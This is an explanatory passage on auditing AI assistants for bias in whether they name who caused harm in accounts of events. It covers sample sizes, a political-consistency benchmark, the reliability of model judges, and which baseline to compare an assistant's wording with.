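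An auditor needs far less data to detect a bias in an assistant's text than to detect its effect on readers. Suppose an assistant names civilians in 95% of its accounts and officers in 90%. By the same formula, detecting this gap would take about 430 accounts of each kind. If leaving out the agent lowers blame by 9 points, the gap would lower average blame by 0.45 points, which would take around 170,000 readers per group to detect directly. An auditor should therefore look for small biases in the text first. The accounts should cover many different events, because ten descriptions of one shooting provide much less information than one description each of ten shootings.

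The auditor still needs human readers to measure how much each construction matters. The auditor can take pairs of the assistant's own accounts, one that names the agent and one that doesn't, and show each to about 440 people. The questions should ask about blame and penalty separately, and participants should be able to answer that the account doesn't give enough information. Half of them should retell the event before seeing the questions, which could reveal who did it. Another group could read the account that doesn't name the agent, with one later sentence added that does, to test whether a single mention is enough.

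Some measures cover choices as well as opinions. Moreno-Medina and colleagues also asked participants to divide a possible $100 donation between a group that supports officers' well-being and one that supports police reform. Vaguer wording modestly reduced the amount participants allocated to the reform group.

### A benchmark for political consistency

One existing test compares how a model treats matching subjects. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) drew up 50 pairs of topics associated with the American left and right, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. They asked models to describe each topic as good, bad, right or wrong in five ways, producing 1,000 pairs of answers. Another model then rated each pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias.

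This judge used a list of 38 techniques in seven categories. One category, agency and causality, includes the passive ("Mistakes were made" instead of "The CEO made mistakes") and nominalization ("The destruction occurred" instead of "The army destroyed it"). In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote that Christian authorities had persecuted people, but attributed harms connected with Islam to governments, extremist movements and interpretations of religious texts.

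GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% for consistency of tone and framing, and the best commercial model, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4%. These scores average three possible ratings, so 38.0% doesn't mean that 38% of the pairs were free of bias. They also cover all 38 techniques, so they don't show how often GPT-5.5 left out an agent. Scores rose and fell between versions. GPT-5 scored 42.6% and GPT-5.1 scored 31.9%, so each new version needs its own audit.

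The prompts ask for arguments about people and ideas and don't describe an event. The paired topics are also not equivalent. Obama and Reagan did different things in office, so two fair answers about them may differ. A study by Huff and Lucas, which Phan and colleagues cite, is closer to a matched-event test. It found that language models more readily classified hypothetical incidents as terrorism when the perpetrator was Muslim or right-wing than when they were Christian or left-wing.

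A model can be perfectly consistent by being equally vague about everyone, which is a problem for any audit of blame. The benchmark does account for this, because Phan and colleagues also scored how helpful each answer was. When they gave Claude Opus 4.7 the instructions on even-handedness that Anthropic uses in its own app, its consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. Similarly, an assistant that names officers in 40% of its accounts and civilians in 40% shows no gap between them, but its reporting is still poor. An audit should therefore publish both naming rates as well as the difference.

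Phan and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to be more consistent, using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. For open questions about a topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote one subtly left-wing answer and one right-wing answer. A judge placed each of Qwen's answers on a scale between the two. Answers in the middle earned the highest reward, but only if they were also helpful. After training on about 1,000 prompts, Qwen's consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. Training and testing used the same list of techniques, which may have favoured the trained model, but Qwen also improved from 82% to 98% on a separate test of whether models help both political sides equally.

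This method would need a different target to work for blame. The midpoint between "the officer killed him" and "he died" might be "he was killed", which still leaves out a known agent. A better target would reward the model for naming whoever the facts show did it, regardless of which group they belong to, and penalise it for naming anyone else.

### Can a model be the judge?

Having a model judge thousands of texts costs far less than paying people, but the result depends on the judge. The 38.0% for GPT-5.5 comes from its own assessment of its answers. Phan and colleagues repeated the scoring with three other judges and report that the ranking stayed the same. The trained Qwen model did always come first, but the order of the other models changed.

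| Consistency of | Judged by GPT-5.5 | Judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Judged by Claude Opus 4.7 | Judged by DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 56.6% | 59.8% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 37.9% | 44.4% | 36.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 33.1% | 44.8% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 26.8% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 28.7% | 37.5% | 29.8% |
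| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 26.9% | 34.6% | 26.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 29.8% | 32.0% | 24.1% |

GPT-5.5 drops from third to last among the six commercial models when Gemini is the judge, so a company could get a more flattering audit by choosing a judge that ranks its model higher.

A model's judgments can also change with the grammar of what it reads. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, asked four small open models to rate their agreement with policy statements from 1 to 7. They switched the statements between active and passive while keeping the agent. By their measure of variation, ratings of the two versions typically differed by about 1.1 points for the most sensitive model and 0.4 for the least, compared with about 0.3 between repeated answers to the same statement. Ratings from the larger model in each family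 varied less. Turning a verb into a noun while keeping the agent ("make a request" instead of "request") had less effect than switching between active and passive.

In an exploratory test, *Contextual StereoSet* asked models whether a witness to a minor crime would turn to the police, family or a neighbour. GPT-3.5 chose the police 13.2 percentage points less often after "a car was broken into" than after "someone broke into a car". GPT-3.5 is a very old model, and neither study asked about blame. But a full passive did not significantly change how human readers of the police story responded, so a model that is sensitive to one could show an effect on blame that people don't.

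Judges may also disagree most about the cases that matter. Park and colleagues report that their model judges disagreed in 66% of the comparisons about responsibility in which the perpetrator was at issue, and in only 3% of the others. Part of this difference probably comes from how the study grouped the comparisons. Judges recorded whom a distortion affected only if they found one, so texts in which both judges found no distortion would fall into the second group.

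A model can reasonably make a first pass at marking who did what in a text, because people can check its answers against the text. It is a poor substitute for human readers in measuring how much blame a text leads people to assign. If an auditor does use model judges, they should come from companies other than the one that made the tested model, and the auditor should publish each judge's results separately.

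### What should the wording be compared with?

An auditor can compare an assistant's text with its source, with human writing or with the known facts, and the result may depend on which comparison the auditor chooses. Suppose a police statement says that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting", most reporters repeat the phrase, and a court later finds that an officer shot him. An assistant that repeats the phrase after the ruling matches its source and most reporters, but it leaves out the known fact that an officer shot the man.

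The source's wording is the easiest standard to apply, and it suits tasks such as correcting spelling, where the user doesn't want the assistant to change who did what. For summaries, however, an assistant can score well on this standard by copying evasive language. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) asks whether news summarisation software reproduces phrasing that hides police responsibility.

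Human practice is the right baseline for predicting what will change if an assistant replaces human writers, so it belongs in the formula for blame. Matching human practice is a poor goal, though, because an assistant that perfectly matched American television news would also leave out police officers more often than civilians.

The best standard for auditing a report or summary is the known facts, though they are hard to establish and people may dispute them. Auditors can hold the assistant responsible only for facts it received. If it has only the police statement, and the statement doesn't make clear who fired, the assistant should say so and not guess. A sentence doesn't have to name the agent if a nearby one makes clear who acted.

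Even people who have the same facts may disagree about what a writer is entitled to leave out. Three of the researchers in Park and colleagues' project independently reviewed 50 cases that had divided the model judges. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the researchers' agreement was 0.38 in the 32 cases where the judges had disagreed about whether the story distorted the article. It was −0.07 in the 18 cases where the judges had disagreed about whether the narrator's point of view justified the change. One researcher considered the change justified in 15 of those 18 cases, and another in only two.

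These were the most disputed cases, so they don't show how often people would disagree in general. They do suggest that an auditor should ask separately whether the text leaves out a known agent and whether there was good reason to do so. Others can check the first answer against the facts. The auditor should publish the individual answers to the second question along with the texts, so that a hospital or newspaper can apply its own rules about when a writer may leave someone out.
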